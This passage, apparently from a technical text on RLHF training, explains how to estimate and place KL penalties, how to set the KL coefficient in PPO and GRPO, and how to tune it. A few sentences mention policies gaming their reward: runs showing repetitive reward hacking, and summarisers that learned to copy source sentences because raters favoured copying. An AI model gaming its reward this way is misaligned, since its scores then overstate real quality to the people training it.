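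## Estimating the KL divergence and placing it in the reward or the loss

Training code estimates the KL penalty from sampled responses because an exact calculation would have to sum over every possible response, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ responses of just ten tokens. Developers choose a formula for the estimate, then either subtract it from the reward, as PPO usually does, or add it to the loss, as GRPO does. Some combinations of formula and placement do not restrain the policy, and one can push it away from the reference model.

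### Three estimators

The usual formulas come from a blog post, Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*. For a sampled token, let *u* be the reference model's probability divided by the policy's. Then

$$k_1 = -\log u, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log u)^2, \qquad k_3 = u - 1 - \log u$$

The k1 estimator is the log-ratio from the definition of KL divergence, so its average over the policy's samples is exactly the KL divergence. But individual values vary widely, and they are negative whenever the reference model gives the sampled token a higher probability than the policy does. The k2 estimator squares the log-ratio, which removes the negative values and much of the noise but makes the average inexact. The k3 estimator adds *u* − 1 to k1, where *u* = π_ref/π. The added term averages zero over the policy's samples because the sum of π × *u* over all tokens is 1, so the average of k3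 is also exact. Since k1 is −log *u* and log *u* never exceeds *u* − 1, k3 is never negative.

Schulman compared the three estimators on pairs of normal distributions. When the true divergence was 0.005 nats, single k1 values had a standard deviation of 20 times the divergence, compared with 1.4 times for k2 and k3. At 0.5 nats, the three were almost equally noisy, and k2 was 25% too high on average.

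The formulas treat individual tokens differently. Suppose a vocabulary has only two tokens, "yes" and "no". The policy gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the reference model gives them 0.6 and 0.4.

| Token | Policy | Reference | *u* | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.405 | 0.082 | 0.072 |
| No | 0.1 | 0.4 | 4.00 | −1.386 | 0.961 | 1.614 |
| Average over the policy's samples | | | | 0.226 | 0.170 | 0.226 |

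Both k1 and k3 average 0.226 nats, the true divergence, but they differ widely on single tokens. k1 gives "no" a negative value, while k3 gives it the highest value in the table. Either estimate can be misleading when the sample is small. A sample of ten tokens has a 35% chance of not including "no", in which case k1 gives 0.41 and k3 gives 0.07.

*Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* proposes Rao-Blackwellization, a less noisy method that replaces part of a random estimate with its exact average. In the two-token example, averaging over the whole vocabulary would give 0.226 whichever token was sampled. For a long response, the preceding text is still sampled at random, so some noise remains.

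### Why a correct estimate can have a wrong gradient

Schulman was mainly interested in measuring the divergence, and k3 is a good choice for a training log. A penalty, however, affects the policy only through its gradient. The average of an estimator *k* depends on the policy in two ways. The policy determines how often each token appears in the sample, and its probabilities also enter the formula for *k*. The product rule separates the two effects:

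$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[k] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[k\,\nabla \log \pi(y)\big]}_{\text{sampling part}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\nabla k\big]}_{\text{formula part}}$$

The gradient of the expected KL estimate has a sampling part, from how the policy changes which samples are drawn, and a formula part, from how it changes the estimator's value on a given sample. An estimator in the reward contributes only the sampling part, because reinforcement learning treats the reward as a fixed number attached to each sample. An estimator in the loss contributes only the formula part, because automatic differentiation ignores how changing the policy would change the samples. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, warned that this omission may affect open-source libraries, including TRL and Open Instruct, and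 the published pseudocode for GRPO.

The next table applies this to the two-token example. The last column gives the gradient of the penalty with respect to the log-odds of "yes". Training moves against this gradient, so a positive value lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.9 towards the reference model's 0.6.

| Estimator and placement | Expected gradient for a single token | Example |
|---|---|---|
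| k1 in the reward | Reverse KL | 0.161 |
| k1 in the loss | Zero | 0 |
| k3 in the reward | Reverse KL minus forward KL | −0.139 |
| k3 in the loss | Forward KL | 0.300 |

**Putting k1 in the loss** adds noise to training without keeping the policy close to the reference model. The reference model's probabilities don't depend on the policy's parameters, so the gradient of k1 is just ∇log π. Averaged over samples from the policy, this equals the gradient of the sum of the policy's probabilities, which is zero because the sum is always 1.

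**k1 in the reward.** Putting k1 in the reward keeps only the sampling part of its gradient. This gives the correct gradient for the reverse KL because the formula part averages to zero.

**k3 in the loss.** Differentiating k3 gives (1 − *u*)∇log π. The 1 again averages to zero. The rest becomes an average over the reference model's next tokens, because multiplying the policy's probabilities by *u* gives the reference model's:

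$$-\sum_y \pi(y)\,\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi(y)}\,\nabla\log\pi(y) = -\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y) = \nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$$

This is the gradient of the forward KL, which Tang and Munos call the "reverse" KL. In a full response, the policy still generates the text before each token, so the penalty is a forward KL for each token but not for the whole response.

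Putting k3 in the reward omits the forward KL's gradient from the total, leaving the reverse KL's gradient minus the forward KL's. When the policy and reference model are close, these nearly cancel and the penalty has almost no effect. When they are further apart, the gradient can have the wrong sign and push the policy away from the reference, as in the example. The penalty there is 1.614 for "no" and only 0.072 for "yes", so training makes "no" even rarer, although the reference model produces it four times as often as the policy.

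Adding k3 to both the reward and the loss gives the correct gradient, since the gradients from the two terms sum to it (−0.139 + 0.300 = 0.161). Using k2 in the loss also gives the correct gradient, because its gradient, log(π/π_ref)∇log π, is the same as that of k1 in the reward.

### What k3 in the loss restrains

GRPO's usual penalty, k3 in the loss, is therefore a real restraint, but not the one in the objective. In Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, the comparison is between the factors that multiply ∇log π, which are log(π/π_ref) for the reverse KL and 1 − π_ref/π for k3 in the loss. They agree when the models are close and diverge sharply otherwise:

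| Change in a token's probability, from reference to policy | Reverse KL | k3 in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 to 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.001 to 0.9 | 6.8 | 1.0 |
| 0.4 to 0.004 | −4.6 | −99 |

The factor for k3 never exceeds 1, however much the policy raises a rare token's probability. When the policy lowers a token's probability, the factor's magnitude has no limit, so a single sample of a token that the policy now almost never produces can cause a huge update.

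The weak restraint on rare outputs matters for over-optimisation. In the three-response example, the danger was C, a wrong answer that the reference model gave only 1% of the time. Treating each response as a single token, Tang and Munos give the optimum under a forward KL penalty as

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\lambda - r(y)}$$

where λ makes the probabilities sum to one. At β = 1, response C gets a probability of 0.37, compared with 0.05 under the reverse KL. The same β means different things for the two penalties, so a fairer comparison matches the mean proxy reward. Raising the forward penalty's β to 1.55 brings the proxy reward to 0.60, the value for the reverse KL at β = 1. C still gets 0.10, and the mean gold reward is 0.29 instead of 0.46. In simulations with 100 possible outputs, Tang and Munos confirmed that training with k3 in the loss approaches the forward KL's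 optimum and not the intended one.

### How the combinations performed

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues ran the most direct test in *A Comedy of Estimators* (December 2025). They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset, with β between 0.05 and 1. They always sampled responses from the current policy, five per problem, and computed each response's advantage as its reward minus the average reward of the other four.

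The two combinations that fail in theory also failed in the experiments. With k3 in the reward, both models collapsed partly or completely at every β. With k1 in the loss, training was unstable at several values of β on both models. The other two combinations were stable, and k1 in the reward gave better final scores than k3 in the loss.

| Model | Relative gain on mathematics tests | Relative gain on college science tests |
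|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (β = 0.05) | 6.2% | 19.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.9% | 3.7% |

The college tests covered physics, chemistry and biology, which were not in the training data. The gains are consistent in direction, but where they are largest varies by model.

A further experiment on Qwen, at β = 0.1, supports the gradient explanation. Shah and colleagues compared k1 in the reward, k1 in both the reward and the loss, and k3 in both, all of which have the correct expected gradient. The three performed similarly, and all beat k3 in the loss alone. Using k3 only in the reward had caused a collapse, but it worked well when also added to the loss, which supplied the missing part of the gradient.

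However, these experiments compare runs at the same β, which doesn't restrain the policy equally in every combination. Lower values of β gave better scores for both stable combinations, so some of the advantage of k1 in the reward could come from a weaker effective penalty. Tang and Munos avoided this problem by plotting reward against divergence. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on MATH with β = 0.001, the correct gradient and k3 in the loss gave similar curves. Tang and Munos attribute the similarity to the small divergence in those runs, where forward and reverse KL are nearly equal. Shah and colleagues also measured the forward KL and the randomness of the policies' outputs, but neither measurement explained the difference in scores.

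The difference was much larger when the models started far apart. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising the KL divergence on the smaller model's responses. The correct token-level gradient steadily reduced the divergence, while k3 in the loss barely reduced it. The choice between the two stable combinations may therefore hardly matter in a short run with a tight KL budget, but it matters more in long runs that allow the policy to move far.

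Liu and colleagues reached the same recommendation from theory, and proposed k2 in the loss as an equivalent when the samples come from the current policy. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO at β = 0.5. Adding k1 to the loss produced almost the same training curves as having no penalty. This is consistent with its gradient averaging zero, though the noise it adds can destabilize training, as in Shah and colleagues' runs. Compared with k3, k2 in the loss kept the policy closer to the reference model and made the rewards less variable.

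The proof treats the whole response as a single action. For the k2 loss to match k1 in the reward, the code has to sum the log-ratios of all the tokens before squaring. Squaring each token's log-ratio separately leaves out part of the gradient, as the section on later tokens explains. Applying k3 to a whole response is riskier because it involves an exponential. If the reference model's log-probability for a response is 20 nats higher than the policy's, k2 is 200 and k3 is about 485 million.

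That problem arises in practice with diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens in any order and so have no natural token-by-token probabilities. In *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective*, Ou, Han and colleagues (2025) estimated the log-probability of whole responses and tried all three formulas on Sudoku puzzles. Training with k2 was stable and reached the highest reward. The reward stayed low with k3, and with k1 it fluctuated sharply before falling to zero.

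Even a correct KL penalty does not always help. When Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to predict the inputs and outputs of short programs, they got the best results without any penalty.

### When the samples come from an older policy

All of this assumes that the current policy generated the responses. When training takes several gradient steps on a batch, the responses come from the rollout policy instead. PyTorch's documentation, *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, warns that k3 no longer estimates either KL divergence on tokens that the current policy did not generate.

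In the two-token example, suppose the rollout policy produced "no" 30% of the time and the current policy produces it 10% of the time. On the old samples, k1 averages −0.13 nats and k3 averages 0.53, while the true divergence is still 0.226. The gradient of k3 in the loss is 0.83, about five times the correct value for the reverse KL.

The remedy is to weight each token by ρ, the ratio of current to rollout probability that PPO clips. PPO does this automatically when the penalty is part of the reward, because the advantage already carries this weight. GRPO's separate penalty usually lacks it. In its technical report on DeepSeek-V3.2, which also varies the strength of the penalty by domain, DeepSeek (2025) describes multiplying k3 by this ratio:

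$$\text{penalty}_t = \rho_t\,(u_t - 1 - \log u_t)$$

The correction does more than adjust for old samples. Because ρ depends on the current policy, differentiating the product gives two terms, and the parts containing *u* cancel:

$$\nabla\,\text{penalty}_t = \rho_t\big[(u_t - 1 - \log u_t) + (1 - u_t)\big]\nabla\log\pi = \rho_t \log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\,\nabla\log\pi$$

The result is the reverse KL's gradient for that token. It is correct even when ρ equals 1, as long as the code lets gradients flow through the ratio. On the old samples in the example, it corrects the gradient from 0.83 to 0.161. For a token the policy has almost stopped producing, the factor changes from −99 to −4.6 times ρ. DeepSeek blames unbounded factors like the original one for noisy updates that gradually degrade sample quality and destabilise training.

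The ratio corrects only for the choice of the current token, because the text before it still comes from the rollout policy. Correcting for the whole response would require multiplying the ratios of all its tokens, and this product becomes extremely noisy in long responses.

Old samples are unavoidable in asynchronous training, where some machines generate responses while others update the policy. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct this way on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. They used β = 0.005 and three increasing levels of delay between generating responses and training on them. Training was unstable without a penalty but stable with either k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss. The same was true of Qwen2.5-7B on MATH, where k1 in the reward again scored higher. None of the combinations has an exactly correct gradient in this setting,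 so the evidence for the benefit is only experimental. The penalty probably helps because holding every version of the policy near one fixed model also limits how much the versions differ from each other.

### Charging a token for later divergence

A token also affects the divergence of everything that follows it. If the policy opens a response with a word that leads into text the reference model would rarely write, most of the divergence appears later. Penalties in the loss usually ignore this effect because they differentiate each token's cost separately. The correct gradient for a whole response is

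$$\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\sum_{t}\left(\sum_{s \ge t} \log\frac{\pi(y_s \mid x, y_{<s})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_s \mid x, y_{<s})}\right)\nabla\log\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

The inner sum starts at the current token because a token cannot affect the log-ratios of earlier tokens. Suppose three tokens have log-ratios of 0.1, 2.0 and 0.5. A token-by-token penalty uses these values as the weights, while the full gradient adds the log-ratios of all later tokens to each token's own, giving weights of 2.6, 2.5 and 0.5.

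PPO's usual penalty already works this way, since its advantages include future penalties. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* restores the missing costs in GRPO by subtracting them from each token's advantage:

$$A_{i,t} = A_i^{\text{GRPO}} - \beta \sum_{s \ge t} \log\frac{\pi(y_{i,s} \mid x, y_{i,<s})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{i,s} \mid x, y_{i,<s})}$$

This takes about ten lines of code and no extra passes through either model. In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, the method's results on mathematics competitions depended on model size. The table gives the percentage of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts.

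| Model and test | No penalty | Penalty in the loss | Future-KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, AIME 2024 | 53.1 | 51.3 | 63.9 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, AIME 2025 | 27.5 | 22.0 | 45.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 | 29.4 | 46.5 | 41.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 | 34.2 | 50.9 | 42.2 |

The largest model did best with future-KL on all six benchmarks in the paper, but the two smaller models had mixed results. The evidence that future-KL improves scores is therefore weaker than the mathematical argument for it. Adding up many later log-ratios makes the gradient noisier. In Tang and Munos's imitation experiment, including the later log-ratios still reduced the divergence faster than the best token-by-token penalty, and reducing the noise helped further.

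The same paper reports that putting the KL penalty in the reward made GRPO collapse at all three model sizes. This seems to contradict Shah and colleagues, probably because GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards and the methods they used don't. Suppose four responses are all correct and have log-ratios of 10, 12, 14 and 16 nats. After the penalty and the division, their advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34 for any positive β. The division cancels β, just as it cancelled a small format weight when every answer was wrong. On prompts that the policy always solves or always fails, even a tiny β therefore has the same effect as a large one. Developers who keep GRPO's division can avoid this by applying the penalty after it.

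### Checking a training library

Shah and colleagues list the settings that put k1 in the reward in three popular libraries:

| Library | Settings |
|---|---|
| VeRL | `algorithm.use_kl_in_reward=True`, `algorithm.kl_penalty="kl"` |
| OpenRLHF | `kl_estimator="k1"`, with `use_kl_loss` left unset |
| SkyRL | `trainer.algorithm.use_kl_in_reward=True`, `trainer.algorithm.kl_estimator_type="k1"` |

Option names and defaults change between versions, so it is safer to read the code as well. If the code cuts off gradients through the KL estimate and subtracts it from the reward or advantage, the penalty is in the reward. If gradients flow through the estimate and the code adds it to the loss, the penalty is in the loss. The code also shows whether the penalty includes the ratio ρ, and whether any division by a standard deviation comes after the subtraction. The KL curve in the training log isn't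 enough to determine how the penalty is implemented, because many libraries log one estimator and train on another.

The two-token example also works as a test. The policy is (0.9, 0.1), the reference model is (0.6, 0.4), the task reward is zero, β is 1, and advantages are not rescaled. The gradient of the loss with respect to the log-odds of "yes", averaged over many samples, should be near 0.161 for the reverse KL. An average near 0 indicates k1 in the loss, 0.300 indicates k3 in the loss, and −0.139 indicates k3 in the reward.

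A one-token test can't show whether a KL penalty accounts for a token's effect on later divergence, but a two-token test can. In this test, both models assign the same probabilities to the first token, and their probabilities for the second token differ only if the first was "yes". A token-by-token penalty gives the first token an average gradient of zero, while a penalty that includes later divergence makes "yes" less likely.

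## Setting the KL coefficient in PPO

PPO usually subtracts a KL penalty, estimated with k1, from the reward. The coefficient β therefore affects what the critic predicts as well as how far the policy moves. Developers can try several fixed values of β, use a controller that adjusts β to keep the divergence near a target, or omit the penalty and stop training early.

### What the critic has to predict

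PPO applies the KL penalty at every token but adds the reward model's score only at the end of the response. Suppose a response has four tokens, its reward model score is 2.0, and β is 0.1.

| Token | Log-ratio | Reward at this token | Total from this token on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.05 | 1.84 |
| 2 | −0.2 | 0.02 | 1.89 |
| 3 | 1.0 | −0.10 | 1.87 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 2.0 − 0.03 = 1.97 | 1.97 |

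The second token earns a small bonus because the reference model gives it a higher probability than the policy does. The critic learns to predict the last column, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the KL-shaped return:

$$V(x, y_{<t}) \approx \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \sum_{s \ge t} \log\frac{\pi(y_s \mid x, y_{<s})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_s \mid x, y_{<s})}\right]$$

The critic has to predict both the final score and how far the rest of the response will diverge from the reference model. Doubling β from 0.1 to 0.2 would reduce the total reward from the first token onward from 1.84 to 1.68, so the critic would have to adjust even though the responses were the same.

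In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) initialized InstructGPT's critic as a copy of the reward model, which already estimates the score. Both networks had 6 billion parameters even when the policy had 175 billion, partly because 175-billion-parameter reward models trained less stably and made worse starting points for a critic. In *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues (2022) instead initialized the critic from the language model, with a new, random output layer.

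A poor critic hurts the early tokens of a response most. PPO implementations blend observed rewards with the critic's later predictions, using a factor λ that Hugging Face sets to 0.95 by default. The final score therefore enters the advantage of a token 100 positions earlier with a weight of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%, and the rest comes from the critic's predictions, while the token's own KL penalty enters at full weight. Until the critic predicts reasonably well, the early tokens of a long response get a clear signal to stay near the reference model and almost none about quality.

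### A fixed coefficient

Ouyang and colleagues trained policies with a range of β values and had people rate the outputs on a seven-point scale. Ratings were best when β was about 0.01 to 0.02 and poor when it was 0 or 2. The team used 0.02 for its main models. Although these were GPT-3-era models, the result illustrates that a penalty can be too weak or too strong, and that good values can be far below 1.

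A value of β chosen for one reward model does not transfer to another. If the second model's scores are twice as spread out, β has to be 0.04 to have the same effect as 0.02 had with the first. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that human-written demonstrations averaged zero, but a shift does not change the spread.

Putting all rewards on one scale only partly solves the problem of setting β. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) normalised their reward to a variance of 1 on the reference model's responses, but still used a β of 0.1 for summaries of news articles and 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts. They also found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and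 colleagues (2026) make the same point about models of different sizes.

A PPO run rarely reaches the optimum that β defines. For normally distributed rewards with a standard deviation of 1, the optimal policy has a KL divergence of 1/(2β²) nats from the reference model. That is 50 nats for a β of 0.1, but 556 for 0.03 and 1,250 for 0.02. Most runs end long before they diverge that far, so the learning rate and the number of updates also determine their final divergence. A published β is best interpreted alongside the reward model, response length and run length it was used with.

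A larger β also fails to protect abilities that the training prompts don't exercise. PPO made InstructGPT worse on some benchmarks, including the reading-comprehension tests DROP and SQuAD. On a 1.3-billion-parameter model, Ouyang and colleagues raised β as far as 2.0, a hundred times their usual value, and measured divergence from the pretrained model. The model still did worse on these tests, and the reward dropped sharply. Mixing pretraining updates into PPO worked much better. The penalty probably falls short because it is computed only on responses to the training prompts, so the policy can change elsewhere without being penalized.

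### A controller with a target divergence

Because the same β led to different divergences, Ziegler and colleagues fixed the divergence in some experiments and let β vary. After each update, their controller compares the measured divergence *D* with the target *D*₀ and adjusts β:

$$\beta_{\text{new}} = \beta_{\text{old}}\,(1 + K e), \qquad e = \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{D}{D_0} - 1,\ -0.2,\ 0.2\right)$$

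where *K* is the gain. Suppose the target is 6 nats, the measured divergence is 9 and the gain is 0.2. The relative error is 9/6 − 1 = 0.5, which clipping reduces to 0.2. β then rises by 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If the divergence stays that high, doubling β takes log 2/log 1.04, or about 18 updates. Ziegler and colleagues used a gain of 0.1, which limits the change to 2% per update and makes doubling take about 35.

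Their style experiments ran for roughly 1,950 updates (two million samples in batches of 1,024), so a delay of 35 updates hardly mattered. InstructGPT trained for only 500 updates, so the same delay would matter more.

The delay also causes overshoot. At the start of a run, the policy equals the reference model, so the divergence is zero. The error stays at −0.2, and β falls by 2% per update, until the divergence comes within 20% of the target. If that takes 100 updates, β has dropped to 13% of its initial value by the time the divergence nears the target. The divergence then exceeds the target, and β needs at least another 102 updates to regain its starting value. β keeps rising while the divergence is too high, even after β is large enough to bring it down, so the divergence may then fall too far below the target. Holding β fixed until the divergence first nears the target avoids the initial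 drop, and setting a minimum value for β reduces it.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) reports a PPO run with an adaptive KL controller and an initial β of 0.05 in which reward began to fall midway through training. The researchers blame a large deviation from the starting policy, which made the penalty big enough to dominate the reward. PPO without KL control reached a higher reward, but with much higher divergence. Both rewards are proxy scores, so although the controlled run was unstable, the comparison doesn't show which policy was better.

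An adaptive controller may also miss its target. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) combined adaptive control with a search over initial coefficients from 0.2 to 0.4, but still discarded every run that ended with a KL divergence above 20 nats because, in the researchers' experience, larger divergences went with repetitive reward hacking.

### Choosing the target

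When the divergence is below the target, the controller weakens the penalty, which lets the policy drift up towards the target whether or not the extra movement improves the responses. A target above the divergence at which the gold reward peaks therefore leads to over-optimisation. As with any KL budget, setting the target too low usually does less harm than setting it too high.

KL targets also depend on response length. Ziegler and colleagues aimed for 6 nats when training for vivid description and 10 nats for positive sentiment, with 24-token continuations, which is 0.25 and 0.42 nats per token. Over a 400-token answer, 6 nats would be 0.015 nats per token, a far tighter limit.

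A controller is most useful when an experiment compares policies at equal divergence. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested whether using lie detectors to label training data makes larger models less deceptive. Deception also depends on how far the policy moves from the reference model, so with a fixed β they could have mistaken a difference in divergence for an effect of model size. They therefore held the divergence at 0.15 while training models from 600 million to 405 billion parameters with a variant of GRPO.

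### The adaptive penalty in the original PPO paper

Schulman and colleagues also proposed an adaptive β, and the two schemes are easy to confuse. Theirs penalises divergence from the rollout policy. After each round of updates they measured that divergence, *d*, and applied a simple rule:

- If *d* is less than the target divided by 1.5, halve β.
- If *d* is more than 1.5 times the target, double β.

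With a target of 0.01 nats, a measured divergence of 0.02 doubles β. Such large corrections work because each round starts with a fresh rollout policy and zero divergence, so the effect of the new β shows up immediately. Schulman and colleagues found that the starting value of β hardly mattered, for the same reason. Divergence from the reference model, by contrast, builds up over hundreds of updates, and doubling β after each one would make β far too large before the policy could respond.

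Like clipping, the rule limits how far the policy moves in each step, but not in total. Adapting β made only a small difference on the simulated robots, where the adaptive version scored between 0.68 and 0.74 depending on the KL target, and fixed coefficients from 0.3 to 10 scored between 0.62 and 0.72.

Colletti and Holzinger (2026) proved in *KLip-PPO* that clipping has the same gradient as a KL penalty towards the rollout policy with a separate coefficient for each sample. The coefficient is zero for most samples, but where clipping takes effect it is −ρ*A*, which cancels the advantage. Clipping and the penalty produced indistinguishable training curves on five simulated robotics tasks. Clipping therefore already restrains each update adaptively, so a developer who uses it only has to tune the reference-model penalty.

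### PID control

Engineers often use PID controllers, which respond to the current error (proportional), its accumulated sum (integral) and its latest change (derivative). Zhou (2026), in *Pixelis*, applies one to β while training an 8-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images and videos:

$$\frac{\beta_{\text{new}}}{\beta_{\text{old}}} = 1 + 0.30\,e + 0.05\,I + 0.10\,\Delta e$$

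Here *e* is the relative error in a smoothed estimate of the divergence, *I* is its running sum, and Δ*e* is its change since the previous update. The target divergence is 0.15 nats per token. Limits on β and *I* keep them from growing without bound.

This controller adjusts β much faster than the 2019 version. If the smoothed divergence stays 50% above the target, the first four updates multiply β by 1.175, 1.2, 1.225 and 1.25, which more than doubles it.

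Zhou's formula also helps explain why the older controller overshoots. Both formulas multiply β at each update, so the changes add up in log β. Ziegler and colleagues called their controller proportional, but its log β is roughly the sum of all past errors, which makes it an integral controller in the usual sense. The correction from past errors persists until errors of the opposite sign cancel it. In Zhou's formula, the derivative terms add up to a multiple of the current error. They provide the immediate response that the older controller lacks, and they ease the penalty as soon as the divergence begins to fall.

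Zhou reports that PID control settles faster and overshoots less than proportional updates, and chose gains that kept the overshoot below 10%. Both Zhou and Hollinsworth and colleagues use a form of GRPO for the policy update. With PPO, changing β this quickly would also keep shifting the critic's target, so the same gains may be too aggressive.

### What current libraries do

According to Lambert, most practitioners have gone back to a small fixed β or to none. Hugging Face's TRL library included the 2019 controller up to version 0.11.4, and a later rewrite removed it. TRL's current PPO trainer, now in the library's experimental section, uses a fixed `kl_coef`, 0.05 by default, and has no setting for a target KL. Open-instruct, the training code behind Tülu 3, also uses a fixed 0.05.

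PyTorch's *AdaptiveKLController* and OpenDILab's *Source code for lightrft.trainer.kl_controller* also implement the adaptive controller, but users set a "horizon" instead of the gain. The gain is then the number of samples in an update divided by the horizon, so a batch of 1,000 with a horizon of 10,000 gives a gain of 0.1. Changing the batch size without changing the horizon therefore changes how much β moves at each update.

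### No penalty, with early stopping

The remaining option is to set β to zero, save checkpoints and keep the one with the best held-out quality. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty acted like early stopping, which supports this option, at least for the gold reward in their setting. Ouyang and colleagues got poor ratings at β = 0, but their sweep over β didn't test whether an earlier checkpoint would have done better.

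A single run without a penalty covers the whole range of divergences, while a sweep needs a run for each β. The stopping point doesn't need to be exact. On the illustrative curve with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.4, suppose the policy reaches its peak gain at 20 nats after 200 steps. Unpenalised divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so the policy reaches 40 nats at about step 283, where it still has 93% of that gain.

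Early stopping is less suitable when the reward doesn't measure something the reference model does well. Ziegler and colleagues asked people to judge only the style of a continuation, and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. Ramamurthy and colleagues trained a model to continue film reviews positively, with a sentiment classifier as the reward. Without the penalty, the policy easily reached high scores, but its text became less natural, as measured by perplexity under another language model. In such tasks, staying close to the reference model is part of the goal. A penalty then has an advantage, since Gao and colleagues found that penalised runs earned more proxy reward than unpenalised runs at the same divergence.

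### A tuning procedure

1. **Fix the reward scale.** Score a few thousand responses from the reference model, and use their mean and standard deviation to normalise all later scores. Keep these two numbers constant so that the effective β doesn't drift.
2. **Sweep β over a logarithmic range.** Values such as 0, 0.01, 0.03, 0.1 and 0.3 cover a lot of ground in five runs. Keep the learning rate, batch size and number of updates the same, and repeat the most promising values with another seed.
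3. **Measure quality independently.** At regular checkpoints, record the divergence per response and the quality on new prompts, using human raters or a reward model that played no part in training.
4. **Plot quality against measured divergence**, with one curve for each β, and choose from the plot.

Suppose the final checkpoints look like this. The quality figures follow the same illustrative curve.

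| β | Measured KL (nats) | Held-out quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3 | 1.35 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 1.68 |
| 0.03 | 22 | 1.79 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 1.54 |
| 0 | 110 | 0.63 |

A KL coefficient of 0.03 gives the best result, but 0.1 gives 94% of that quality with less than half the divergence. Because measurements are usually noisy, 0.1 is usually the safer choice. With 500 independent comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points, so a gap of less than about 6 points between two policies could easily be due to chance.

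The earlier checkpoints show whether the penalty does more than slow the policy's drift. The run with β = 0 passed through 22 nats on its way to 110. If its quality there was also about 1.79, the curves coincide, and stopping that run early would have worked as well as the penalty. If the penalised run was clearly better at the same divergence, the penalty is worth keeping. For later runs with other seeds or model sizes, the developer can set the chosen divergence as a controller's target instead of repeating the full sweep, but a new reward model requires measuring a new curve.

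The choice of β is only as reliable as the quality measure used to make it. The summarisers that Ziegler and colleagues trained copied whole sentences from their sources, and raters preferred these summaries even to ones written by people. The researchers suspect that the raters were checking for copying as a quick test of accuracy. Choosing β by those ratings would have favoured whichever policy had best learned to copy.

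## Setting the KL coefficient in GRPO, or removing it

DeepSeek's first GRPO recipe used a larger KL coefficient (β) than most PPO recipes. Within a year the company had cut it by a factor of 40, and many developers then dropped the penalty. The published values are hard to compare because GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, so the strength of a given β relative to the original reward varies from prompt to prompt.

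### From 0.04 to zero

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) used a KL coefficient of β = 0.04. It sampled 64 responses per question, limited each to 1,024 tokens, and scored them with a learned reward model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lowered β to 0.001. For R1-Zero, the version trained without instruction tuning, DeepSeek sampled 16 responses per question and rewarded them using rules that checked the answer and the format. Responses could be up to 32,768 tokens long, and later up to 65,536. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the KL penalty never measured R1-Zero's total change over its 10,400 training steps.

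Part of this 40-fold cut in β may offset R1-Zero's longer responses. Each response gets one reward, but its divergence adds up over its tokens. (Dividing the loss by the response length shrinks the reward and the penalty equally, so the balance between them stays the same.) At 0.05 nats per token, a response of 1,024 tokens has a divergence of 51 nats, which gives a penalty of 2.0 at β = 0.04. A response of 32,768 tokens has a divergence of 1,638 nats, which gives a penalty of 1.6 at β = 0.001. The comparison is rough because these are the maximum lengths and most responses were shorter, but it suggests that R1-Zero's overall penalty was weaker by much less than a factor of 40.

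*DAPO* then removed the penalty, arguing that long reasoning can take a model far from its starting point anyway. Dr. GRPO, another 2025 variant, removed both the penalty and the division by the standard deviation. According to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026), both argued that the penalty was needlessly conservative for long reasoning. *Olmo 3* (2025) adopted both of Dr. GRPO's changes. Its developers considered dropping the penalty common practice by then. They wanted less restricted updates and reported neither over-optimisation nor instability without it.

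Removing the KL penalty is safer with verifiable rewards than with a reward model, because a program that compares final answers stays equally accurate however unusual the reasoning becomes.

### What β means after the division

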